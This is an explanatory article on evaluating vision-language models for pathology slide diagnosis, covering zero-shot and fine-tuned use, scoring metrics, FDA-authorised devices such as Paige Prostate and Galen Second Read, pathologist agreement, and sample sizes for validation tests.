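# Using vision-language models in pathology without task-specific training: the evidence and how to judge it

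## How vision-language models read tissue slides, and what zero-shot and fine-tuned mean

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from tissue and cells. Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining a thin slice of tissue under a microscope, and they describe what they see in a written report. A vision-language model is a machine-learning model trained on images and text together, so a user can classify an image or ask questions about it in ordinary words. Since 2023, several research groups and companies have trained such models on pathology images. General-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini also accept images of tissue.

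Earlier pathology software mostly handled one task at a time, such as finding metastases in lymph nodes, and each new task required a new set of expert-labelled slides. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *A visual-language foundation model for computational pathology* that this approach cannot continue when there are thousands of possible diagnoses, many of them rare. A vision-language model can attempt a new task from a description alone. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model gets no labelled examples of the task, either in training or in the prompt. A laboratory considering such a model must decide whether zero-shot use is accurate and dependable enough, or whether it must first train the model on the task. The first practical question is how much of the slide the model receives.

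### From biopsy to patches

Technicians fix the biopsy in formalin, embed it in paraffin wax, cut it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain them. The usual stains are hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the whole glass slide at high magnification to produce a whole-slide image.

*Quilt-1M* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2023) gives a size of up to 120,000 by 120,000 pixels, or 14.4 billion in total, for slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive that supplies slides for many pathology tests. MedGemma, Google's medical model, takes images of 896 by 896 pixels, or about 0.8 million in total (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025), so someone has to choose what to leave out of a slide that large.

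One option is to shrink the slide to a thumbnail. *SlideBank* (2026) tested its method for answering questions about whole slides against general-purpose and medical models, giving each of those models only one thumbnail of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. On the largest slides, each thumbnail pixel replaces a square of about 117 by 117 original pixels. If the slide was scanned at ×40 magnification, where each pixel is roughly 0.25 microns wide, that square is about 29 microns wide, the width of a large cell. The thumbnail therefore shows the overall layout of the tissue but not the nuclei.

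The model can instead be given a patch, a small square at full detail. A patch of 256 by 256 pixels at ×20 is about an eighth of a millimetre across, and the largest slides would yield about 220,000 of them at full resolution, or fewer if empty glass is excluded. If a pathologist picks the patch, they have already done part of the diagnosis by finding the place that matters. A test on hand-picked regions is therefore easier than a test on whole slides, and a laboratory should not expect the same accuracy from both.

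Software can also process every patch and combine the results. Lu and colleagues' program separates tissue from background by colour saturation, cuts the tissue into patches at ×10 and processes each patch independently, so the result for one patch contains no information about its neighbours. Ding, Wagner and colleagues, in *A multimodal whole-slide foundation model for pathology*, add some of that context with a second network that takes the patch results arranged as they were on the slide. They trained it on regions of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, about 4 millimetres across, and a full slide can give it more than 10,000 patch results at once. Another approach, included in *SlideBank*'s comparison, uses an agent, which is a program that moves around the slide step by step and selects regions and magnifications. An agent can give a wrong answer because it selected the wrong region or because it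 misread the right one.

### Contrastive models

Most zero-shot work in pathology builds on CLIP, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step compares every image in a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs with every caption in the batch, then adjusts the networks to make the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

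The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the image vector u and the text vector v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Classification reuses this machinery. The user writes a prompt for each possible class, such as "this is lung adenocarcinoma", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. **The model then chooses the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector.**

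In this simplified example, a slide has only four patches and contains either adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma, the two most common forms of non-small-cell lung cancer. The similarities are invented.

| Patch | "lung adenocarcinoma" | "lung squamous cell carcinoma" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The model classifies patch 1 as adenocarcinoma because 0.31 is higher than 0.27. It classifies patch 4 as squamous cell carcinoma. Patch 4 may show only connective tissue, but the user gave no prompt for that, and the rule always selects one of the classes provided.

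To get one answer for the slide, Lu and colleagues average only the K highest similarities for each class, a method called top-K pooling that they took from an earlier system, MI-Zero. With K = 2, adenocarcinoma scores 0.30 and squamous cell carcinoma 0.255, so the slide is classified as adenocarcinoma. Averaging all four patches gives 0.225 and 0.235, which would change the classification to squamous cell carcinoma. Lu and colleagues tried five values of K between 1 and 100 and reported the best-scoring one. Finding the best value requires labelled slides, so a laboratory without them would have to fix K in advance. They also warn that the method is better suited to tasks in which each class has its own distinct pattern than to those in which a single small area of tumour should make the whole slide positive.

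Many programs convert the similarities into percentages. CLIP first multiplies each similarity by a scale factor, which is learned during training and which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. With a factor of 100, the gap of 0.04 on patch 1 becomes a 98% probability of adenocarcinoma, but with a factor of 10 it becomes 60%. Because the same image and prompts can give such different percentages, a percentage shouldn't be read as the chance of being right until someone has checked it against known cases.

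### Chat models

A chat model produces free text instead of similarities. *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology* introduced one such model, PathChat, in 2024, and the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes its parts. An image encoder called UNI turns the picture into a series of vectors. A small network, the projector, converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, then uses the converted vectors and the user's question to write an answer piece by piece.

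The developers trained the system in two phases. They first trained the encoder and projector on 1.18 million captioned pathology images, leaving the language model unchanged. They then trained all three together on 456,916 instructions containing almost a million questions and answers about pathology.

The user of a chat model does not have to supply a list of classes and can add the patient's history to the question. However, free-text answers are harder to score. If the reference diagnosis is squamous cell carcinoma and the model writes "poorly differentiated carcinoma, probably squamous", someone has to decide whether that is correct. Many tests avoid this by using multiple-choice questions. A more serious problem is that the language model has learned enough about disease from text to write a plausible diagnosis from the question and the history, with little help from the image. Evaluations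 therefore need a separate test of grounding, the degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows.

### Image-only encoders with a trained classifier on top

UNI can also work without a language model. It is one of a family of encoders trained on images alone by self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves. In a typical exercise, the network learns to give similar vectors to two different crops of the same image. This requires no expert labels, so the training sets can be very large. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 100 million patches for UNI, 1.3 billion for Prov-GigaPath and about 2 billion for Virchow.

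An encoder of this kind has no text side, so users cannot question it in words. It outputs a vector, and someone has to train a classifier to turn that vector into a diagnosis. For single patches, a simple statistical model is often enough. Whole slides are harder because the label usually gives only a diagnosis, such as "adenocarcinoma", without identifying which of the thousands of patches contain it. Multiple-instance learning addresses this problem. In the attention-based version that Lu and colleagues use, the encoder computes a vector for each patch. A small network then assigns each patch a weight, the program adds the weighted vectors into one vector for the slide, and a final layer converts that vector into class probabilities. Training adjusts the small network and the final layer until the slide-level predictions fit the labels, which also gives the useful patches more weight.

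Chanda, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A new era in computational pathology*, think that image-only models may still do better than vision-language models on some tasks because their training concentrates on visual features. In their view, adding language lets a model classify images without task-specific training and lets users search for images using words. A laboratory does not have to choose between the two kinds of model, because it can use a contrastive vision-language model zero-shot at first, then train a classifier on the features from its image encoder once labels are available.

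### The main models

- **PLIP** (2023) is a contrastive model from Stanford. Its developers used just over 200,000 image-text pairs, mostly from pathologists' posts on Twitter, as Stanford Medicine describes.
- **QuiltNet** (2023) is a contrastive model that Ikezogwo and colleagues made by continuing CLIP's training on one million pathology pairs, most of them from teaching videos on YouTube.
- **BiomedCLIP** (2023) is a contrastive model for biomedicine in general; *BiomedCLIP* (2023) describes its 15 million pairs from 4.4 million scientific articles.
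- **CONCH** (2024) is Lu and colleagues' contrastive model, with an added part that writes captions, trained on 1.17 million pairs from human pathology.
- **TITAN** (2025) is Ding and colleagues' slide-level model, trained on 335,645 whole-slide images, with pathology reports for about half of them and captions that PathChat generated.
- **PathChat** (2024) is a pathology-trained chat model.
- **MedGemma** (2025) is Google's open medical chat model, whose training data included about 32.6 million pathology patches besides X-rays and images of skin and eyes.
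- **GPT** is OpenAI's general-purpose series of chat models, which runs ChatGPT.
- **Gemini** is Google's general-purpose series of chat models.

The last two names each cover many versions, and most published pathology tests used versions older than those on sale in December 2026. A result for "GPT" means little without the version and the date. The pathology-trained models are also changing. Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues (2026) present PRISM2 in *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue*. It is a slide-level model trained on 2.3 million whole-slide images and on questions and answers drawn from 700,000 reports.

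### Training on pathology and training on the task

CLIP was poorly prepared to read tissue images. Radford and colleagues listed detecting tumours in lymph nodes among its weaknesses, and they doubted whether testing a model without examples is meaningful for a task that almost no human could do without being taught. To address this, later models were trained on pathology in general, which is different from training on the specific task.

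CONCH shows the difference between training in pathology and training on a task. Its developers trained it on captions from across pathology, but not on lung slides labelled to separate adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma. A laboratory that uses it to separate them without further training is using a pathology-trained model zero-shot. ResNet50, an older image network trained on everyday photographs, can supply image features to a classifier trained on labelled lung slides. That system has task training but no general training in pathology. Researchers use "fine-tuning" for both kinds of training. QuiltNet, for example, is a fine-tuned CLIP, but it has had no training on a particular laboratory's task. From here on, fine-tuning means further training of a model's weights on labelled examples of the task.

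Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" for performance on datasets the model has not seen, but the model may still have seen the same categories. A caption in its training data may well name the disease being tested. The *MedGemma Technical Report* reserves the label "out of distribution" for data unseen at every stage of development, and does not apply it to its pathology test set. A good score on that set, even with no examples in the prompt, is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will perform at a hospital whose slides are new to it. Lu and colleagues add that accidental overlap between training and test data becomes more likely as training collections grow.

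Once the task is fixed, a laboratory can adapt a model to it by degrees.

| Degree | What the laboratory supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only (zero-shot) | A description of the task or the names of the classes | Nothing in the model |
| In-context examples | A few labelled images in each prompt | Nothing in the model |
| Linear probe | Labelled images, from a handful per class upwards | A simple classifier on top of a frozen encoder |
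| Partial fine-tuning | More labelled images | Some of the weights, such as the last layers or small added modules |
| Full fine-tuning | Often thousands of labelled images or more | All the weights |

In-context image examples suit chat models, because a standard contrastive model's prompt can't include images. Multiple-instance learning belongs beside the linear probe because it also keeps the encoder frozen, though the classifier on top is larger. Some methods, such as *MI-VisionShot* (2024), fall between the rows. It uses a few labelled examples to build a prototype for each class, which makes the result less dependent on prompt wording and requires no retraining. At the far end, Lu and colleagues fully fine-tuned CONCH's image encoder to grade prostate cancer, using 189,484 labelled image regions from 4,622 slides.

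Radford and colleagues point out that a contrastive model's zero-shot rule is already a linear classifier, with weights that the text encoder produces from the prompts. A linear probe has the same form but fits its weights to labelled images. With enough labels, its accuracy is therefore roughly the upper limit for zero-shot use of the same encoder. A laboratory can use this to find out why a prompt fails. If the probe succeeds on the same task, the encoder has captured the difference between the two diseases and the problem is the prompt's wording. If the probe also fails, better wording will probably not help.

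Labels can also influence results through the choice of prompt. If a team tries fifty phrasings and keeps the one that scores best on labelled slides, the model itself is unchanged, but Lu and colleagues note that this is no longer strictly zero-shot.

### What the usual scores measure and hide

Published tests report their results using several scores. For a yes-or-no task such as "cancer or no cancer", most of these scores are based on the same four counts: diseased cases the model flags, diseased cases it misses, disease-free cases it passes, and disease-free cases it flags by mistake.

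| Score | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of diseased cases that the model flags | False alarms: a model that flags every slide scores 100% |
| Specificity | The share of disease-free cases that the model passes as clear | Missed disease: a model that passes every slide scores 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | The average of the per-class accuracies | Which class the errors fall in, and how common that class is in practice |
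| F1 | The harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly diseased | How many disease-free cases the model correctly passes |
| Area under the ROC curve | The chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random disease-free one | Performance at the one cut-off that the laboratory will actually use |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement with the reference diagnosis beyond what chance would produce | Whether the disagreements are missed cancers or false alarms |

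An invented example shows how far the scores can diverge. Out of 1,000 biopsies, 100 contain cancer. The model flags 90 of these and 90 of the 900 clear ones. Sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy are all 90%. But half of the 180 flagged biopsies are false alarms, so precision is 50%, F1 is 0.64 and kappa is 0.59. A paper could truthfully report any of these numbers. The area under the ROC curve cannot be calculated from these counts, because it depends on how the model ranks all the cases, and the counts come from a single cut-off.

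How good a score is also depends on the number of classes. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50% with two classes and 3.3% with thirty, so 60% is poor with two but may be respectable with thirty. With more than two classes, researchers often weight each class's F1 by its size, so good results on a common diagnosis can hide failure on a rare one. For grading tasks, such as the Gleason patterns of prostate cancer, they tend to use a quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises errors between neighbouring grades less than errors between distant ones. A model that grades many tumours one grade too low can still score well, even where the difference decides whether the patient gets treatment.

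## Deciding what accuracy would be good enough

A sensitivity of 80% can be useful for one task and dangerous for another, depending largely on whether anyone else looks at the slides the model gets wrong. Regulators therefore judge a device against its intended use, meaning the precise task, tissue, user and role for which the developer has tested it. A laboratory evaluating a vision-language model should write down the same details before testing, because without them nobody can tell whether a result such as "90% accurate on prostate biopsies" is good or bad.

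### Which error harms the patient

| Intended use | Example | Error that harms the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Rechecks biopsies that a pathologist has called benign | Mainly a false alarm that the pathologist accepts; a miss leaves the first diagnosis as it was |
| Sorting | Moves suspicious slides to the front of the queue | A miss, which delays the diagnosis |
| Ruling out | Removes slides that look clear from the queue | A miss, because no pathologist sees the slide |
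| Autonomous diagnosis | Issues the diagnosis without a pathologist | Either error |
| Biomarker screen | Predicts from a routine slide whether a tumour has a genetic change that a drug targets | A miss, if a negative result cancels the molecular test |
| Drafted report | Writes text for a pathologist to edit and sign | A wrong or missing statement that the pathologist overlooks |
| Non-diagnostic chore | Checks scans for blur | A bad scan that passes the check and hides disease |

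Software used as a second reader needs the least accuracy, provided the pathologist reads as carefully as before. If pathologists speed up because they expect the software to catch their mistakes, its misses begin to matter. Sorting cases and ruling out cancer can use the same model at the same cut-off, but missing a cancer when sorting delays the diagnosis by days, while a cancer wrongly ruled out may go unnoticed for years.

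In autonomous diagnosis, false cancer diagnoses and false benign ones both reach the patient directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the harms when it authorised Paige Prostate, software that marks suspicious areas on prostate biopsies. According to its decision summary, available in *Paige Prostate* by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, a false cancer diagnosis may lead to unnecessary treatment and psychological harm. A false benign diagnosis would probably delay treatment and in some cases lead to more illness and death.

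A biomarker screen can be safe despite many false positives if every positive result is checked with a molecular test. If the screen replaces that test, a false positive may put a patient on a drug that cannot work.

Drafted reports need a different measure because one report contains many statements about tumour type, grade, size and margins. If a report has ten statements and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, about 18% of reports will contain at least one error. The useful measure is the share of signed reports with an error that would change treatment.

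Chores such as checking scan quality carry the least risk, but they still carry some because scan quality affects diagnosis. The summary for Paige Prostate attributes Paige Prostate's false alarms to blur, pen marks and other artefacts. In August 2026 the FDA cleared Leica Biosystems' Aperio iQC DX. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record lists it as image viewing and management software, and Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (2026) describes Leica's newly cleared quality-control software as AI-assisted.

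### What the percentages mean for 10,000 slides

Suppose a laboratory processes 10,000 slides and 10% of them contain cancer. That makes 1,000 slides with cancer and 9,000 without.

| | Sensitivity and specificity both 95% | Sensitivity and specificity both 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Cancers missed | 50 | 200 |
| False alarms | 450 | 1,800 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 68% | 31% |
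| Slides passed as clear | 8,600 | 7,400 |
| Passed slides that contain cancer | 1 in 172 | 1 in 37 |

The share of alarms that are true is precision, which medical studies usually call the positive predictive value (PPV). With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p (the share of slides with cancer), it is:

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

As a rule-out tool, the 95% model would save pathologists from reading 8,600 slides, but 50 cancers would be missed because no pathologist would review those slides. Most laboratories would find that hard to defend, and the 80% model would miss 200 cancers.

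The 80% model could still help as a second reader. If pathologists find 900 of the 1,000 cancers and the model flags 80% of the 100 they miss, they could recover 80 more. This calculation depends on the model's sensitivity on the slides that pathologists miss, which may be much lower than its overall sensitivity. For example, a model with 95% overall sensitivity misses 50 of the 1,000 cancers. If all 50 are among the 100 that pathologists miss, the model catches only half of those 100.

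The share of a model's alarms that are true, its positive predictive value, depends on prevalence as much as on the model. If 1% of 10,000 slides contain cancer, a model with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity produces 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so just 16% of its alarms are true. Published test sets often contain far more disease than routine work does, so a positive predictive value measured on such a set will be too high for the laboratory's own slides. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, although they also change when the test cases are unusually easy or hard.

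### What the FDA accepted for Paige Prostate

In September 2021 the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, the first AI software of its kind to be authorised. The pathologist reads the slide first and then turns on the software, which either reports nothing suspicious or marks the single spot most likely to be cancer. Its developer, Paige.AI, trained it for this one task on 33,543 slide images.

Paige.AI tested the software alone on 728 slides, each from a different patient. It correctly flagged 294 of 311 cancer slides, a sensitivity of 94.5%, and correctly left 392 of 417 benign slides unflagged, a specificity of 94.0%. The scoring was strict because a cancer slide counted as missed if the software marked the wrong place, as it did on 8 of the 17 missed slides. The test was also harder than routine work because about half of the cancer slides had tumours of half a millimetre or less.

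Cancer slides made up 43% of this test set. If they made up 10%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 64% of the slides flagged as cancer would contain it.

In the reader study, 16 pathologists examined 527 slides, 171 of them with cancer. They read each slide without the software and then immediately again with its result. Average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, an increase of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity rose from 88.4% to 89.5%, which could be due to chance.

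Readers differed widely around this average. Unassisted sensitivity ranged from 73.1% to 96.5%. With assistance, the pathologist with the lowest score gained 24 points, while one of the two urological specialists gained 0.6. Most of the improvement came from pathologists changing "no cancer" to "defer for more information", which the study counted as a positive result. They changed 6.2% of cancer slides from "no cancer" to "defer" and 1.6% from "no cancer" to "cancer".

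The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be substantially smaller than 7.3 points. A man having a prostate biopsy often has 12 to 14 samples taken, and cancer frequently appears in several, so a pathologist who misses it on one slide may still find it on another. Pathologists in the study also couldn't order the special stains they would use in practice. *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer*, a briefing from NICE, the body that assesses health technology for England, notes that the available studies were mainly retrospective and that none came from the UK.

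### Why a lower sensitivity was enough for a second read

In January 2025 the FDA cleared Galen Second Read (K241232), software that checks only prostate biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign. Its maker, Ibex Medical Analytics, tested the software alone on slides from 347 such cases. In its summary to the FDA, Ibex reported a slide-level sensitivity of 81.0% and specificity of 91.6%.

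Galen's lower sensitivity doesn't show that it is worse than Paige Prostate, because the two sensitivities were measured on different kinds of slides. Paige Prostate's is the share it found of all cancer slides in its test set, while Galen's is the share it found of cancers that a pathologist had already missed. The pathologists' sensitivity on those slides was 0% by definition, so each correct flag is a chance to correct a diagnosis, and each miss leaves the benign diagnosis in place. Galen's label forbids using it to rule out cancer, where missing 19% of cancers would be unacceptable.

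The estimate of slide-level sensitivity is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 69.2% to 92.9%. A laboratory should consider that range before treating 81% as an established minimum.

False alarms were the main cost. At the level of the whole case, specificity was only 46.9%, so the software flagged at least one slide in more than half of the cases without cancer. This follows from having several slides per patient. If errors were independent, a specificity of 91.6% per slide would leave about 50% of eight-slide cases and 45% of nine-slide cases free of false alarms. **A laboratory should therefore set its requirements per case as well as per slide.**

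Ibex also ran a study with 12 pathologists at four sites. With the device, their sensitivity rose from 90.5% to 93.9% and their specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. Of their initial benign readings, 113 had missed a positive slide and 1,027 were correct. With the device, the pathologists corrected 41 of the missed positives but also changed 36 of the correct benign readings to positive. The FDA cleared the device even though it led to roughly one new false positive for each missed positive corrected. In its summary, Ibex suggests using extra stains to check whether a flagged slide is positive.

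The 41 recoveries amount to 36%, well below the software's 81% in the other study. The two studies used different slides, so comparing these figures doesn't show how many correct flags the pathologists rejected. But results varied widely between pathologists. One recovered eight of nine missed positives, while two others recovered none of the 11 they had missed between them. The benefit of a second reader depends on what people do with its flags, which testing the model alone can't measure.

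### The FDA set no numerical pass mark

Neither summary gives a minimum sensitivity or specificity. Innolitics' entry for Paige Prostate lists the acceptance criteria as "Not specified". The federal rule for this type of device, eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, requires performance that is "acceptable, as determined by FDA". It also requires a comparison of the intended users with and without the software, and a label that restricts the device to supporting a pathologist's full review of the slide.

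Much of the safety comes from the restriction. In its 2021 announcement of Paige Prostate, the FDA said that a qualified pathologist's evaluation reduces the risk from false results, because the pathologist also considers the patient's history and can order more tests. The 94.5% figure was acceptable under those conditions, so a laboratory that removed the pathologist could not assume that the same target was good enough.

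### Newer authorised devices

Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counted only seven FDA authorisations of algorithms for whole-slide images up to April 2026, four of them for older systems that score special stains. The modern devices all perform narrow tasks, and none is a general model that a user can ask about any tissue.

Hologic's Genius Cervical AI, authorised in January 2024, works on cervical smears rather than tissue and selects suspicious cells for a human to review. In the study that the FDA summarised, reviewers at four sites examined 1,960 usable slides both with the device and with a microscope alone, three times per slide. For high-grade precancer or worse, sensitivity was 81.5% with the device and 74.0% with a microscope alone, and specificity was 94.8% with the device and 97.2% without it.

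The overall gain did not extend to every site. At one site, sensitivity rose from 54.4% with manual reading to 83.8% with the device. At the site with the best manual reading, it fell from 87.4% to 77.5%. A laboratory with strong readers could therefore lose accuracy by adopting a tool that improves accuracy on average. The result for cancer itself is less certain because the study had only 96 readings of cancer slides. Reviewers called four of them negative with the device and one without it.

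ArteraAI Prostate, authorised in July 2025, estimates a patient's risk over ten years rather than detecting cancer, so agreement with a pathologist would be the wrong test. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026) describes the software's main study, which followed 886 patients for a median of 8.2 years. The ten-year risk of distant spread was 28.1% in the group the software rated high-risk and 3.3% in the low-risk group. Artera (2026) announced the clearance of a similar product for early breast cancer in May 2026.

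### How often pathologists agree

Any accuracy target based on human performance depends heavily on the diagnosis. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 readings by 115 US pathologists, who read 60 cases each, with diagnoses agreed by three experts. Overall agreement was 75.3%, but it was 96% for invasive cancer and only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without meeting the criteria for cancer.

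The type of error also matters. In the same study, readers called 17.1% of atypia cases ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a condition in which cancer cells remain inside the milk ducts, according to *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*. They did so for only 2.2% of benign cases without atypia. A DCIS diagnosis often leads to surgery.

Elmore and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen relatively difficult specimens, so the overall error rate in their study is probably higher than in everyday work. The DCIS review shows how strongly case selection affects such figures. In six studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, pathologists diagnosed 0% to 3.2% of benign breast lesions as DCIS. In five studies limited to cases sent for a second opinion, the range was 0% to 34.5%.

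Skin pathology has a similar pattern. *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) covered 240 biopsies of pigmented skin lesions. Pathologists matched the reference diagnosis 92% of the time for plainly benign moles, 25% for moderately abnormal moles and 43% for early invasive melanoma. According to Vogt's *Certain Melanomas Are Often Misdiagnosed*, the researchers concluded that diagnoses in the range from moderately abnormal moles to early invasive melanoma were "neither reproducible nor accurate".

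Specialist training helps with some of these cases but can't remove the uncertainty. In *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, agreement was good for high-grade DCIS, moderate for low-grade DCIS and low for some less common lesions. A British and Irish study, *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, gave 13 breast experts ten biopsies that local groups had already failed to agree on. Such cases may have no reliable answer to test a model against.

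### Is matching a pathologist the right standard?

Pathologists' accuracy is a natural starting point, because their diagnoses are what patients get now. For an assistive tool, it is more relevant to compare the same pathologists with and without it, as in the FDA studies. A model that is less accurate than its users can still help if it catches mistakes they would miss, and a more accurate one can do harm if they trust it when it is wrong.

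For ruling out disease or autonomous diagnosis, "as good as a pathologist" is too vague a standard because pathologists differ in accuracy. In the Paige Prostate study, a model with 80% sensitivity would have been more sensitive than two of the 16 readers and less sensitive than the other 14. Those readers also worked without special stains or colleagues' opinions, so their scores understate the accuracy of a working laboratory. The same problem arises with DALPHIN, which compares chat models with pathologists. A fair target is the accuracy of the laboratory's final diagnosis, after all its usual checks.

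A model can also match a pathologist's score while making worse errors. If both miss 5% of cancers, but the pathologist misses only tiny tumours and the model misses some large, aggressive ones, the model is more dangerous. The laboratory should decide before the test which mistakes would disqualify a model however rarely they occur, and a pathologist should review every cancer the model misses in the test.

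The reference diagnosis limits what a test can show. If 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong, a perfect model will score only 90%, and a model that repeats the labellers' mistakes will score higher. Paige.AI took its slide labels from the original diagnostic reports. Ibex used two expert pathologists for the test of Galen alone, with a third to settle disagreements. A panel like this costs more but is worth it for difficult diagnoses. Where experts still disagree, a later molecular result for a biomarker, or the patient's outcome for a risk estimate, is better evidence than another opinion, if it is available.

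### How many cancers to test

A model that finds all of the first 20 cancers it sees may still miss one in ten. The chance of finding 20 out of 20 with a true miss rate of 10% is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below some limit m, the laboratory needs enough cancers that a model with a miss rate of m would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

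The value of n is 59 for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a quick approximation, in these cases 60 and 300.

These are the minimum numbers, and they apply only if there are no misses. With one miss, the laboratory would need 93 cancers to support a miss rate below 5%, or 473 to support one below 1%.

| Misses in the test | Cancers needed for a miss rate below 5% | Cancers needed for a miss rate below 1% |
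|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The laboratory must choose the row before the test starts. If it keeps adding slides until the results look good, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

A good model can also fail the smallest test. One with a true miss rate of 2% would find all 59 cancers only 30% of the time. If the test used 181 cancers and allowed up to four misses, passing would still support a miss rate below 5%, and the same model would pass about 70% of the time.

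Only cancer slides count towards these totals. At 10% prevalence, a laboratory would need about 590 consecutive slides to get 59 cancers and about 2,990 to get 299. It can save time by choosing known cancers from its archive, but the selection should include small tumours and rare types in realistic numbers. To measure specificity, the laboratory also needs a separate set of benign slides, and the same formula applies to false alarms.

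The calculation assumes that the slides are independent. Ten slides from one patient come from the same disease and usually the same processing, so they provide less evidence than ten slides from ten patients. The standalone study of Paige Prostate excluded 119 of its original 847 slides from the analysis for this reason. The totals also apply separately to each group the laboratory wants a guarantee for. If 299 cancers include only 15 of a rare type and the model finds all 15, the true miss rate for that type could still be as high as 18%.

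## Testing a contrastive model with no labelled cases

A contrastive model can classify slides without labelled examples, but a laboratory still needs labelled slides to find out how often the model is right. The laboratory should use those labels only for the final scoring, after it has fixed the prompt wording, the magnification and the way it combines patch scores. Changing the wording alone can shift a score by more than the difference between an old model and a new one.

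### The procedure

1. Write several phrases for each class. Choose a few names for each disease, such as "invasive lobular carcinoma of the breast" and "breast ILC", and put every name into a few sentence templates, such as "an image of ...". If some slides may show normal tissue, write phrases for that too, because the model can only choose from the classes on the list.
2. Turn each phrase into a vector with the text encoder f, then average the vectors for each class. Moreno, Meseguer and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot segmentation of skin tumors*, write this for N names and M templates as w = (1/NM) × Σ f(phrase), summed over all N × M phrases.
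3. Separate the tissue from the empty glass and cut it into patches at one magnification. For CONCH, Lu and colleagues used patches of 256 by 256 pixels at ×10 and shrank them to 224 by 224.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between each patch and each class vector. A slide with 5,000 patches and three classes gives 15,000 similarities.
5. Pool the similarities into one score per class, either over every patch (mean pooling) or over the K best matches (top-K pooling). Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PathLang*, let K grow with the slide: K = max(10, rN), where N is the number of patches and r is a fixed share. With r at 1%, a slide of 20,000 patches contributes 200 and a biopsy of 500 contributes 10.
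6. Give the slide the class with the highest score. Once every slide has an answer, compare the answers with the reference diagnoses and compute balanced accuracy with a confidence interval.

Lu and colleagues computed their 95% intervals by bootstrapping. A program draws slides at random from the test set, putting each one back, until the new set is as large as the original. It scores the model on that set, repeats the process 1,000 times and reports the range of the middle 95% of scores. If some patients have several slides, the program should draw patients instead.

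A formula gives a rough check. For C classes, with accuracy aᵢ on the nᵢ slides of class i, the standard error of balanced accuracy is:

SE = (1/C) × √(Σ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) / nᵢ)

The interval extends about two standard errors above and below the estimate. With 75 slides in each of two classes and 90.7% accuracy in both, the interval runs from about 86% to 95%.

### CONCH's results by task

In 2024 Lu and colleagues compared CONCH with PLIP, BiomedCLIP and the general-purpose CLIP. Percentages in the table are balanced accuracy.

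| Task | Test set | Classes | CONCH | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtypes | 150 slides | 2 | 91.3% | BiomedCLIP, 55.3% |
| Lung cancer subtypes | 150 slides | 2 | 90.7% | PLIP, 78.7% |
| Kidney cancer subtypes | 225 slides | 3 | 90.2% | PLIP, 80.4% |
| Colorectal tissue types | 7,180 patches | 9 | 79.1% | PLIP, 67.4% |
| Tissue types in lung adenocarcinoma | 4,693 patches | 3 | 71.9% | PLIP, 62.4% |
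| Brain tumour subtypes | 573 slides | 30 | 37.1% | BiomedCLIP, 20.1% |
| Gleason patterns in prostate cancer | 2,122 patches | 4 | Weighted kappa 0.690 | BiomedCLIP, 0.550 |
| Growth patterns of lung adenocarcinoma | 143 slides | 5 | Kappa 0.200 | PLIP, 0.08 |

CLIP did little better than guessing on most tasks with most prompts. On breast subtypes, all three comparison models scored between 50.7% and 55.3%, where guessing would score 50%.

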